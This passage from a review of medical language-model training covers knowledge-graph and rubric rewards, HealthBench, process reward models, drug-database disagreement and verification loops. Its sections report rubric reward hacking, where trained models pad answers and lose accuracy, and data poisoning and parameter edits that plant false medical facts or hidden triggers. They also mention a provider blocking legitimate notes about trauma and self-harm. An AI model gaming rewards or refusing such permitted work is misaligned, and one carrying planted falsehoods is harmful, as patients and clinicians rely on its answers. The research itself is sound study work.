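Lung-R1 had the highest diagnosis score of the 20 systems tested, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which scored 4.21. The graph-based reward contributed almost nothing to this result. In a smaller version, fine-tuning on the graph questions alone lowered the diagnosis score from 3.70 to 3.49, while fine-tuning on the patient records alone raised it to 4.26, and using both raised it to 4.35. The graph did help during fine-tuning, because it guided the reasoning written for the patient records. Without any written reasoning, the score was only 4.19.

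Lung-R1 also had some advantages over its rivals. The training reward and the test used the same marking scheme for diagnoses, which makes the evaluation partly circular. "Pulmonary infection" alone made up 36% of the reference diagnoses, and a model trained on similar records could have learned to use such labels. The marking was also inconsistent. For a patient with severe pneumonia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 gave essentially the same five diagnoses, yet one scored 3 and the other 4. Lung-R1-14B also scored 4. All three models left out that the pneumonia was severe, although the patient had twice needed a ventilator.

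In MedCEG's ablations, removing the reward for chain completeness lowered scores the most, by 2.0 points on the similar benchmarks and 1.3 on the others. Rewarding only the answer and its format brought little improvement over fine-tuning. Performance fell sharply when Mu and colleagues used the full graph of each explanation instead of the essential part, so a more detailed reference is not necessarily better. Kansal and Jha found that reinforcement learning without fine-tuning did not consistently beat fine-tuning alone. In that experiment, 5,000 examples worked better than all 24,660.

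An experiment outside medicine suggests a way to test whether a knowledge graph's content matters. *When Knowledge Graphs Help Reinforcement Learning* trained programs on simple grid puzzles with help from a graph, then shuffled the graph's links while keeping their number the same, and most of the benefit disappeared. If a medical model did just as well with a shuffled graph, its gains would have to come from something other than the graph's medical knowledge, such as practice at writing longer explanations.

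### Can a model learn to judge the reasoning?

Developers can grade reasoning with a second trained model instead of a formula. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, hoped that learning to grade would also make a model better at diagnosis, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They gave models notes about intensive care patients with ten candidate paths through UMLS and asked which path was valid. Fine-tuning and GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on this task from 19.3 to 85.0 out of 100. But when the same model had to write the diagnoses for 237 new notes, its score fell from 21.1 before training to 13.0 after. Other training methods avoided most of this fall, but none clearly improved diagnosis on these notes.

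One reason may be that Khatwani and colleagues counted a path as valid if it started from something in the patient's notes and ended at one of the patient's diagnoses within two links. No clinician had to find the steps between them convincing, so the model may have learned only to recognise where good paths end. Kansal and Jha offer another explanation, that the training did not build up from short chains of facts to longer ones. The scoring also misses some correct answers because it compares words too. In one example, the model answered "hyperkalemia" but the expected answer was "K excess", and both mean high potassium.

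A process reward model grades each step of a model's reasoning. Developers can use the grades as a training reward or to choose the best of several answers. Med-PRM (2025) checks each step against retrieved medical guidelines and other texts. Clinicians can therefore inspect the grading standard more easily, but the system can still retrieve the wrong guideline for the patient.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, tested whether such graders find errors. They took 6,500 medical questions with correct reasoning and had language models insert 14 kinds of error, such as inventing a finding, ignoring the patient's circumstances or removing a safety check. In one case, the altered reasoning includes an invented tumour marker result but still reaches the correct diagnosis. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. In a separate check on 1,000 questions, the physicians' labels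 for individual steps agreed with a kappa of 0.69, so even experts sometimes disagree about which step is wrong.

The main score averages how well a grader identifies wrong steps and how well it identifies correct ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75.4%, among the 20 general and medical models that Zheng and colleagues prompted to act as graders. They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using Med-PRM's training objective, and it scored 86.6%. The errors in its training data were created in the same way as those in the test, so it might do worse on mistakes that models make spontaneously.

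Even this grader missed nearly half of the errors involving a missing prerequisite and about a third of those involving safety. To catch such an error, a grader has to detect that no step before "Start lisinopril" checked the man's potassium. If developers used this grader as a reward, the model would often be rewarded even when it skipped the safety check. Training on examples of these errors raised the detection rate by 20.2 percentage points for safety errors and by 7.4 for missing prerequisites. Physician review of the training data cut false alarms on correct reasoning from 5.6% to 2.1%.

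These studies measured exam answers, agreement with a recorded diagnosis, or the quality of written reasoning, but none measured harm to patients. Zeng and colleagues state that they did not test treatment, choice of medication or safety judgement. MedPRMBench grades the severity of its errors with a fixed formula that puts 97.3% of the altered arguments in the top two of four levels, so the grades do little to distinguish the errors that would injure someone. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* describes a more relevant evaluation, in which people judge a model's diagnoses using a questionnaire adapted from research on diagnostic safety, though this still measures expected harm rather than what happens to patients.

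### Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Gaur and Sheth acknowledged that an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. For this reason, *VeriLLMed* (2026), a tool for finding errors in medical models, prompts the model for a structured path of concepts and links instead of free text. A path is easier to compare with a graph, but the model could also have composed it after reaching its answer.

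Training data may teach a model to skip ruling out other diagnoses. For Lung-R1, a language model wrote the reasoning for each patient record after seeing the correct diagnosis. MedCEG's reference graphs contain only what leads to the correct answer. A doctor assessing a patient who has fainted would consider bleeding, a stroke and a heart attack, and would need reasons to rule them out. An explanation written backwards from a known diagnosis of high potassium can easily leave all that out.

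Rewarding the written reasoning steps can therefore improve the explanation without changing how the model chooses its answer. The better explanation is still useful because a doctor can check each claim in it.

Testers can check whether the stated reasons decided the answer by using pairs of cases that differ in one fact, as they can for guidelines. Suppose the model advises against lisinopril and gives the man's potassium of 6.1 as the reason. If it still advises against lisinopril when his potassium is a normal 4.2 and nothing else in the record changes, the potassium probably did not decide the first answer. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, found few studies that examine reasoning behaviour. It notes that clinicians who read the reasoning catch things that standard scores miss, but that this takes too much expert time to do on a large scale.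 Comparing answers to paired cases takes much less expert time.

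## Can clinicians' own grading criteria serve as the training goal?

A knowledge graph can store the fact that spironolactone raises potassium, but it has no entry for how to tell an anxious man this without making him afraid to take either of his drugs, or for whether to mention the blood tests before the cough. Clinicians make such judgements every day, and can write them into a rubric for a particular case, with criteria such as "Tells him that he needs a blood test". A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and developers can use the total score as a training reward.

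Rubrics therefore extend reinforcement learning to questions that have no single correct answer, and they can also help where one exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which combining answer checking for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### HealthBench and its successor

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, with about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions. An answer gains points for doing what it should and loses points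 for doing what it should avoid, and more important criteria carry more points. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. A smaller set, HealthBench Consensus, keeps only the most thoroughly validated criteria.

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 at the launch, almost twice the 0.32 scored by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its answers also outscored those written by doctors, though OpenAI pointed out that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

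HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and in about a third of its examples doctors deliberately tried to make a model fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 outside it. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, and it is unclear how much of the 11-point gap between GPT-5.4's two scores is due to the product and how much to the test's design.

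Scores have risen since. In October 2026, AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional*, a leaderboard of published results, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 69.2, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 64.2. This ranking may mean little. Another leaderboard, LLM Reference, lists a score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, measured by OpenAI's own method, and warns that it is not comparable with the scores in Anthropic's reports.

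### How points make up for a danger

Suppose the man with heart failure does mention his spironolactone this time, and asks what he should know about lisinopril. A doctor might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Explains that the two drugs can raise potassium and that he needs blood tests | +10 |
| Asks about his kidneys and his other medicines | +7 |
| Describes the cough and the dizziness | +5 |
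| Suggests a salt substitute to help his blood pressure | −8 |

The last item is dangerous because many salt substitutes consist largely of potassium chloride. The usual score is

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points,

with negative results counted as zero. A thorough answer that meets all four criteria, including the dangerous one, scores (10 + 7 + 5 − 8)/22 = 0.64. A brief, safe answer that meets only the first scores 10/22 = 0.45. Reinforcement learning would push the model towards the thorough answer and its salt substitute.

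A bigger penalty is a poor remedy because the size needed grows as criteria are added. The penalty would have to exceed 12 points to put the brief answer ahead, or 22 if the doctor added two more harmless criteria worth 5 points each. If avoiding the salt substitute is a hard constraint instead, the thorough answer scores zero however long the rubric is, and the brief one wins with 0.45. An answer that is both thorough and safe still scores 1, so the constraint doesn't favour brevity for its own sake.

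The drawback is that the score now depends heavily on one decision by the grader. If the grader misreads "avoid salt substitutes" as a recommendation to use them, a perfect answer receives no credit.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on about 20,000 medical questions. Doctor-written rubrics are scarce, so they had GPT-4o write an average of 7.5 criteria per question from a reference answer. GPT-4o also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one version, the program added up the weights of the criteria met, and in another, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

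The single mark worked better. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model whose grader used no rubric. HealthBench's doctors did not help write the training criteria, so the gain carried over to a test written by other people. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so the evaluation is partly circular.

A second experiment used doctors' own criteria as the training goal. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

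| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Doctors' criteria were clearly better than none, but a model given a good answer to work from wrote criteria that were just as useful. That could save a lot of expert time. Removing the pitfall criteria from model-written rubrics made no difference to the score, which is less reassuring because those criteria should cover the dangerous mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model is bad at foreseeing which mistakes matter.

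A sample rubric from the paper illustrates the risk. A man's blood is dangerously acidic, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly can harm him. With the weights above, an answer that applies the formula to the patient's figures and recommends all 780 earns 0.32, while a short answer that recommends 150 and explains why earns 0.49. But two of the criteria have two parts. One requires the calculation and then the reduced dose, and the other requires the severity of the acidosis and the need for caution. If the grader accepts the first part of each as enough, the dangerous answer earns 0.51, more than the safe one.

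### Higher scores, worse answers

Graders do make this mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained medical models with two different graders and had three stronger models recheck the grading. The weaker grader was GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* also used. The stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. Credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for an incomplete list, made up 36% of all the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed.

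Even with the better grader, training made the answers worse in other ways. Using the rubric, the three strong models rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of questions, but without it they rated the untrained model's answers better on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

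Mahmoud and colleagues think the reason is how their training rubrics allocated points. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact, a stock warning or a piece of formatting. Under 9% were for getting facts right or leaving something out. HealthBench is better balanced, at 76% and 22.5%. A model can collect points for inclusion by writing more, and the trained models did write longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not test whether different criteria would have prevented the problem.

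*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding the criteria scores together. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on both HealthBench's ordinary criteria and the HealthBench Consensus criteria. The consensus criteria were not used in training and concern the main decision, such as whether the answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care. The ordinary score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the consensus score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one that required the referral not to be buried in text.

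The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

Length alone does not explain the damage. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but left the consensus score at 27.1. The gains also did not carry over to MedQA, the set of licensing-exam questions, where the model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6% and a larger version's stayed level.

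### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the lisinopril rubric, the blood tests and the salt substitute could form one group, worth 10 + 8 = 18 points, and the other two criteria could form a second, worth 7 + 5 = 12. The thorough but dangerous answer now fails the first group and scores 12/30 = 0.40, while the brief, safe answer scores 18/30 = 0.60. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

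| Training of Qwen3-4B | Consensus criteria | Ordinary HealthBench criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up as usual | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same words recovered about a third of the loss, so the way the points combine is one cause. It can't be the only one, because the ProRubric model still did much worse than the untrained model on the consensus criteria. Points still add up across groups, and the ProRubric model's answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's.

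These results support hard constraints as a training signal less strongly than the arithmetic suggests. Partial credit within each group did about as well, at 36.3. Putting every criterion into a single group matched ProRubric on the consensus criteria but gave a lower ordinary score. With a single group, all the model's answers to a question earned the same reward in about two-thirds of cases, so the training method had nothing to compare. An all-or-nothing rule may be more useful for deciding whether to release an answer than for teaching a model to write one.

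Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers from the same rubric dataset improved the HealthBench score about as much as ProRubric did, which weakens the case for rubric rewards. It also raised the consensus score to 66.3, well above the untrained model's. Although it cut the MedQA score by 5.7 points, this simpler method is worth trying before turning criteria into a reward.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians, graded the answers in these comparisons. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on added points, but how often they did so differed widely, at 66% and 94% of pairs respectively.

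### The Dual-Track Benchmark

A rubric can also apply the same criteria to every case. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark, which has 17 safety criteria and 13 effectiveness criteria. Seven senior clinicians weighted the criteria from 1 to 5 over three rounds of rating. A lethal drug interaction, a missed suicide risk and an ignored severe allergy each have a weight of 5, and a sound follow-up plan has a weight of 2. Thirty-two specialists then revised 2,069 questions across 26 hospital departments and defined a good answer to each.

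Six models from the first half of 2025 averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness, though newer models may do better. Scores were 13.3% lower on high-risk questions (weight 4 or 5) than on the rest. The weakest areas included forbidden drugs, dose calculations, lethal interactions and allergies, all of which a hospital might want to set as hard constraints.

The models were also inconsistent when asked the same question repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had each model answer 60 questions ten times and kept the worst score for each question. The worst score matters because a patient who gets only one answer may get that one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average worst score was below 0.1, and even the best model lost about a third of its score.

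A model that fails one of the paper's two sets of criteria isn't rejected, even though the paper calls them "gates". The total is a weighted average, so full marks on two questions about follow-up plans and one about reading test results make up for the points lost by missing a lethal interaction. The weights are also debatable, since falsified medical information has a weight of 3, the same as correctly diagnosing a common disease.

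MedGPT beat the runner-up by 15.3% overall and had the best safety score. It belongs to Medlinker, the company that employs the paper's lead author. On HealthBench Consensus, which other people wrote, its lead over DeepSeek-R1 shrank to almost nothing (0.90 to 0.89). Wang and colleagues take this result as confirmation of their ranking, but it could equally mean that MedGPT suits its own company's idea of a good answer.

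DeepSeek-R1 was also the grader. Wang and colleagues repeated the grading with three other models, and the ranking barely changed. But the scores differed by an average of 0.23 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper describes as small. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than a figure such as 54.7%.

### Whose judgement?

Any rubric reflects the views of whoever wrote it, and clinicians often disagree. When cancer specialists judged 411 Dual-Track criteria independently, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45. A single specialist set the standard in 22 of the 26 departments, so the level of agreement there is unknown. A model trained on one specialist's criteria would learn that person's habits as well as medical knowledge.

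One way to handle disagreement among doctors is to keep only the criteria that several of them accept, as HealthBench Consensus does. This is sensible for clear dangers but works less well for questions such as how many needless emergency visits to tolerate, because dropping the contested criteria leaves the model without guidance on a choice it still has to make. Doctors can also reach agreement through discussion. In the four departments with more than one specialist, a second round of review raised agreement from around 90% to at least 95.9%, although some of the increase may reflect deference to a confident colleague.

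A better defence is the usual one for explicit knowledge, that people can find and correct it. A pharmacist who thinks 8 points is too little for the salt substitute can change that number, whereas a reward model trained on thousands of preference votes has no such number to change.

Criteria written for one country may also be wrong in another. "Call 911" is the right advice in the United States but useless in most other countries. A baby with a fever may need a malaria test in Nigeria but not in Norway, unless the family has been travelling. HealthBench's 262 doctors come from 60 countries, so some countries can have had only a few. The Dual-Track questions are mainly Chinese. When professional translators put 210 of them into English, the models ranked in roughly the same order, but translating a question doesn't change the guideline behind its answer. Wang and colleagues plan to compare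 guidelines across regions in a later version. Until someone does, a hospital elsewhere would have to review the criteria before training on them.

Patients have had little say in these criteria. Clinicians, data specialists and engineers chose the Dual-Track criteria, and doctors wrote HealthBench's. Patients usually can't judge whether a potassium limit is correct, so it is fair to leave that to doctors. But the man on lisinopril knows better than his doctor whether he could find the blood test in a page of advice, and whether he would rather put up with dizziness or with higher blood pressure. He could write criteria for how easy the advice is to follow and help set the points for trade-offs like the one between dizziness and blood pressure, while clinicians keep control of the criteria for dangers that no number of points should offset.

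## What if the encoded knowledge is wrong, incomplete or out of date?

Models learn the mistakes in the drug tables, guidelines, graphs and rubrics they are trained on. If a drug table wrongly states that spironolactone lowers potassium, a model may learn to recommend potassium tablets to a man with heart failure who takes the drug, and a scorer built from the same table will reward that recommendation. Developers therefore need to know which faults to look for in a source, how common they are, and how to correct them after training.

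### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Example | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false link | An entry states that spironolactone lowers potassium. | The model advises the man to take potassium tablets. |
| A missing link | The graph does not connect trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, with high potassium. | He gets a bladder infection, and the system raises no objection to trimethoprim. |
| A true link without its conditions | "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes", with nothing about kidney function | The model recommends metformin to someone whose kidneys have almost failed. |
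| A superseded guideline | Old advice to take aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack | A healthy 75-year-old starts taking aspirin and has a serious bleed. |
| A term matched to the wrong concept | A note uses "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the software reads it as multiple sclerosis. | The answer ignores the valve. |

A pharmacist who reads through the graph can spot the false entry about spironolactone, but not the missing one about trimethoprim. To find that gap, the pharmacist has to start from a list of known dangers and look up each one. The metformin entry would pass an accuracy check because it is true, even though it leaves out a condition. Large medical graphs often lack such conditions. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiReCT* that UMLS doesn't provide diagnostic thresholds, dosage or context-dependent details.

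*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives two examples of such faults in answers. In one, the answer cites a US guideline on statins for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195, although the recommendation excludes people with levels above 190. The patient may well need a statin, but this guideline is the wrong reason to prescribe it. In the other, the answer gives the patient's value for the enzyme creatine kinase as 204.50, which was the value for a different enzyme, lactate dehydrogenase. The creatine kinase value was 39. Checking the source would not reveal this kind of mismatch, because it arises when software or a model reads the patient's record.

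### How much do sources disagree?

Counting the errors in a drug database requires a correct one to compare it with, so researchers usually measure disagreement between databases instead. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. All the patients took an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Together, the databases flagged 1,143 pairs of drugs as potential interactions. Only 107 pairs (9.4%) appeared in all three databases, while 799 (69.9%) appeared in just one.

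Even among the 107 pairs they shared, the databases agreed on severity for only 39 and on what to do for only 35. Micromedex rated the interaction between apixaban, an anticoagulant, and diclofenac, a painkiller that can also cause bleeding, as major, while Drugs.com rated it moderate and Lexicomp minor.

A database may deliberately leave out trivial interactions, so these figures aren't error rates. But how a developer merges the three databases affects patients. Counting a pair as dangerous if any database lists it gives 1,143 pairs and probably many needless warnings. Counting only pairs that all three list leaves 107 and misses any real danger listed in only one or two. Averaging the severity ratings would give apixaban with diclofenac a "moderate" rating and hide the disagreement.

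The severity scales are also hard to combine. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares three databases used in Switzerland, which have four, five and six severity levels. *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers* also found low agreement for a common class of antidepressants. It suggests that the checkers may differ in how often their publishers update them and in what they count as an interaction. *An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software* found poor agreement between Medscape and Lexicomp for people with chronic kidney disease.

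Databases agree even less about herbal medicines. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, 104 of 120 interacting herb-drug pairs appeared in only one of four databases. Agreement between the databases was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.065).

Some drugs are missing from interaction databases altogether. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found that Drugs.com did not include 43 of the psychiatric drugs the study looked up. The paper names tiapride, a drug used in alcohol withdrawal, as one of the most important gaps in the databases it compared. If a search for interactions with tiapride finds nothing, the software should report "drug not covered" rather than "no interaction found", because a doctor who sees the second message may reasonably assume that someone has checked.

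Language models can introduce further errors when they extract graphs from text, but there is less evidence on how many. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* tested models on a related task, extracting test names, values and units from images of 313 medical reports, and none scored above 75.1 out of 100. One model misread a measurement of 114 × 55 mm as 11455 mm. Reading images is harder than reading clean text, so the score is only a rough guide to how accurately models extract graphs.

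### Falsehoods planted on purpose

Someone could also add false medical claims to the web pages and other text that developers collect for training. Alber and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when false text made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government site about patient safety, also concludes that a small amount of misinformation can make a model harmful.

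Benchmarks miss this because they ask a few questions about each of many subjects. If five questions out of 5,000 concern the drug in the false text, a model that gets all five wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points. Developers would see a much clearer change if they tested that drug alone, but they don't know which drug to test.

Adding accurate text to the training data may not reduce the harm done by false text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that roughly the same small number of malicious documents compromised all of them, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The same pattern held during fine-tuning. These documents planted a hidden trigger rather than a medical falsehood, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests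 that a very low percentage of bad text does not make a large dataset safe.

An attacker could also alter a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing a small part of a model's parameters can insert a false medical fact that affects its other output without reducing its performance on other biomedical tasks. A hospital that downloads a model therefore needs to know who has handled it, in addition to its test scores.

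Alber and colleagues used medical knowledge graphs to filter out harmful answers, and the filter caught 91.9% of them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that 81.3% of the filter's alarms were correct, though its reported F1 score of 85.7% implies about 80.3%. By either figure, about one alarm in five was false.

In ordinary use, a much higher share of the filter's alarms could be false than in the test. If Alber and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, it wrongly flagged about 22 of every 100 harmless ones. At that rate, if only one answer in 100 is harmful when patients use the system, 10,000 answers would produce about 92 correct alarms and more than 2,200 false ones. Because the filter relies on its graph, it may also pass a falsehood that the graph contains.

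### What experts should check in a source

Each claim needs a recorded source and date. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers can record these. The graph, published in November 2026, covers ready-made traditional Chinese medicines for children with flu. The researchers divided 142 publications into 1,294 short passages and gave each passage an identifier. A language model then extracted facts from the passages, with instructions to add nothing of its own, and people checked the facts against the original text. Every fact in the graph remains linked to the passage it came from.

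A doctor who doubts a dose can look up the sentence it came from. Four of the five physicians who tried the system reported finding both the original publication and the relevant evidence. The final literature search was on 4 September 2026, so users can also tell that the graph can't contain a guideline published after that.

Tracing a claim to its source doesn't show that it's true. Li and colleagues also rated the quality of the three guidelines they included and stored the ratings in the graph. But the rating tool mainly measures how carefully experts developed a guideline, so a highly rated guideline can still rest on weak trials.

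When sources conflict, Li and colleagues keep both claims and record where each came from. This is better than letting the latest entry overwrite the earlier one, because a doctor needs to know when two guidelines give different doses for a four-year-old. The hospital still has to decide which dose the system should recommend. If developers train a model on both doses without choosing between them, it may give different answers to the same question.

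Experts must also look for missing conditions and exceptions, which they can record in graphs like those in *DiReCT*. These graphs draw on diagnostic guidelines and cover 25 categories of disease. Some links connect a finding to the diagnosis it supports, and others connect a general diagnosis to a more specific one, such as a particular type of heart attack. The graph can therefore require evidence for each step.

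Nine physicians used these graphs to annotate 511 hospital notes, marking the findings that justified each step, and three senior experts verified their work. This is a good way to test a graph, because the doctors will notice when it requires evidence that real notes don't contain. But when that happened, for example because a patient had not had a certain test, Wang and colleagues asked the physicians to add plausible findings to the note. That makes sense for a benchmark, but an audit should count such cases, since they show where the guideline and everyday practice differ. Each note also had only one final diagnosis, so the notes are of little use for finding exceptions that arise when a patient has several illnesses.

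No one can check a large graph in full. Abdullah and colleagues' graph, used to score answers about drugs, has about 3.2 million links, and checking them all at one minute each would take roughly 30 years of full-time work. Simple random sampling would also miss most of the dangerous entries. Drugs make up less than 2% of the graph's concepts, so a random sample of 1,000 would include fewer than 20.

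A risk-weighted sample avoids this by checking more of the links that could cause severe harm or that the system uses often. The experts should then report the error rate for each group separately. Suppose dangerous links make up 2% of a graph and 5% of them are wrong, while 1% of the other links are wrong. The overall error rate is

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.08%,

which sounds acceptable even though one dangerous link in 20 is wrong.

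Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result, so the record for each part of the source should include the clinician who approved it and the events that would trigger a new review. A yearly review is not enough, because a regulator could withdraw a drug between reviews. Other triggers could be a new edition of a guideline, a safety warning, an injury to a patient, or a rule that doctors keep overriding.

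### Why trained knowledge is hard to withdraw

Suppose a guideline for people who start lisinopril while taking spironolactone used to recommend a blood test within a month and now recommends one within a week. In a retrieval system, a pharmacist can make this change by editing one entry, but a developer who has trained the old rule into a model has no entry to edit, and the model may also have learned the rule from thousands of old web pages.

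The developer can train the model on new examples. But the old advice might return when a patient words the question differently, and the extra training might damage the model's other abilities, so the developer has to test for both. MedGuideX makes new examples easier to produce because its guideline programs can generate new questions and answers after someone edits them, but the model still needs retraining.

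Developers could try to edit the parameters directly, as in the study that inserted false facts. This is risky because changing one fact in that study also affected other answers, and tests on other tasks did not reveal the change. Someone correcting the rule about blood tests would want the edit to affect every question about these two drugs and none about other drugs, but would have no list of the answers it would alter.

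### What retrieval adds

The flu study tested the same language model on 80 questions, with and without access to the graph. Three experts marked the answers without knowing which had been produced with the graph.

| Measure | Model alone | Model with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 2.42 | 3.11 |
| Answers with at least one unsupported statement | 11 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

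The graph clearly helped, but the evaluation is partly circular because Li and colleagues wrote the questions from the publications in the graph. A quarter of the questions were about where evidence came from, which is difficult to answer without access to the sources. Even with these advantages, the graph-based system averaged only 3.05 for accuracy. An answer can therefore avoid unsupported statements and still be wrong or fail to answer the question.

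Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, warn that knowledge in a model's parameters can go out of date and that retrieval alone doesn't make answers reliable. In their Turkish system, the search ranked a relevant passage first for 94.67% of test questions and in the top five for all of them. The answers scored 0.91 out of 1 for faithfulness to the retrieved text, so the model did not always follow that text even when it included a relevant passage.

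Retrieval can also keep a superseded guideline in use. Search software usually ranks pages by how closely they match the question, and an old page may match as well as a new one. Someone has to remove the old page or mark it as replaced.

### Generate, check, revise or reject

Developers can also test each answer before anyone acts on it. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for clinical notes. One model writes a note from a doctor-patient conversation. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then looks up each claim in the transcript, searches for missing facts, checks that the note's sections fit together, and grades unsupported claims by type and severity.

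The system accepts a note only if it meets all of these conditions:

- At least 90% of its claims are free of suspected fabrication.
- It includes at least 90% of the important facts.
- It scores at least 0.60 out of 1 for structure.
- It contains no critical hallucinations.

If a note fails, the first model rewrites only the sections with problems, because a small model asked to fix one section often damaged another. After a set number of rounds, the system rejects any note that still fails. The table shows how many of 250 notes the system accepted from Gemma-3-4B, a small model trained for this task, and from GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025.

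| Rounds allowed | Small model | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no revision) | 26.8% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 75.2% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 83.2% | Not tested |

After three rounds, Fatehi and colleagues also sent the small model's 62 rejected notes to GPT-4.1, which brought the total accepted to 249 of 250. The small model handled two conversations about trauma and self-harm that GPT-4.1's provider had blocked. A hospital that relies on a single outside provider could be left without notes for such patients.

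But acceptance is a circular measure, because the system keeps revising a note until it passes the checks. No clinician judged the notes, and the conversations were synthetic. When Fatehi and colleagues ran the same checks on the reference notes that came with the conversations, only 32.4% passed, and most of the failures were for completeness. Some failures may be false alarms, since a good note leaves out trivial details. Others were probably justified, as one reference note listed a drug nobody had mentioned.

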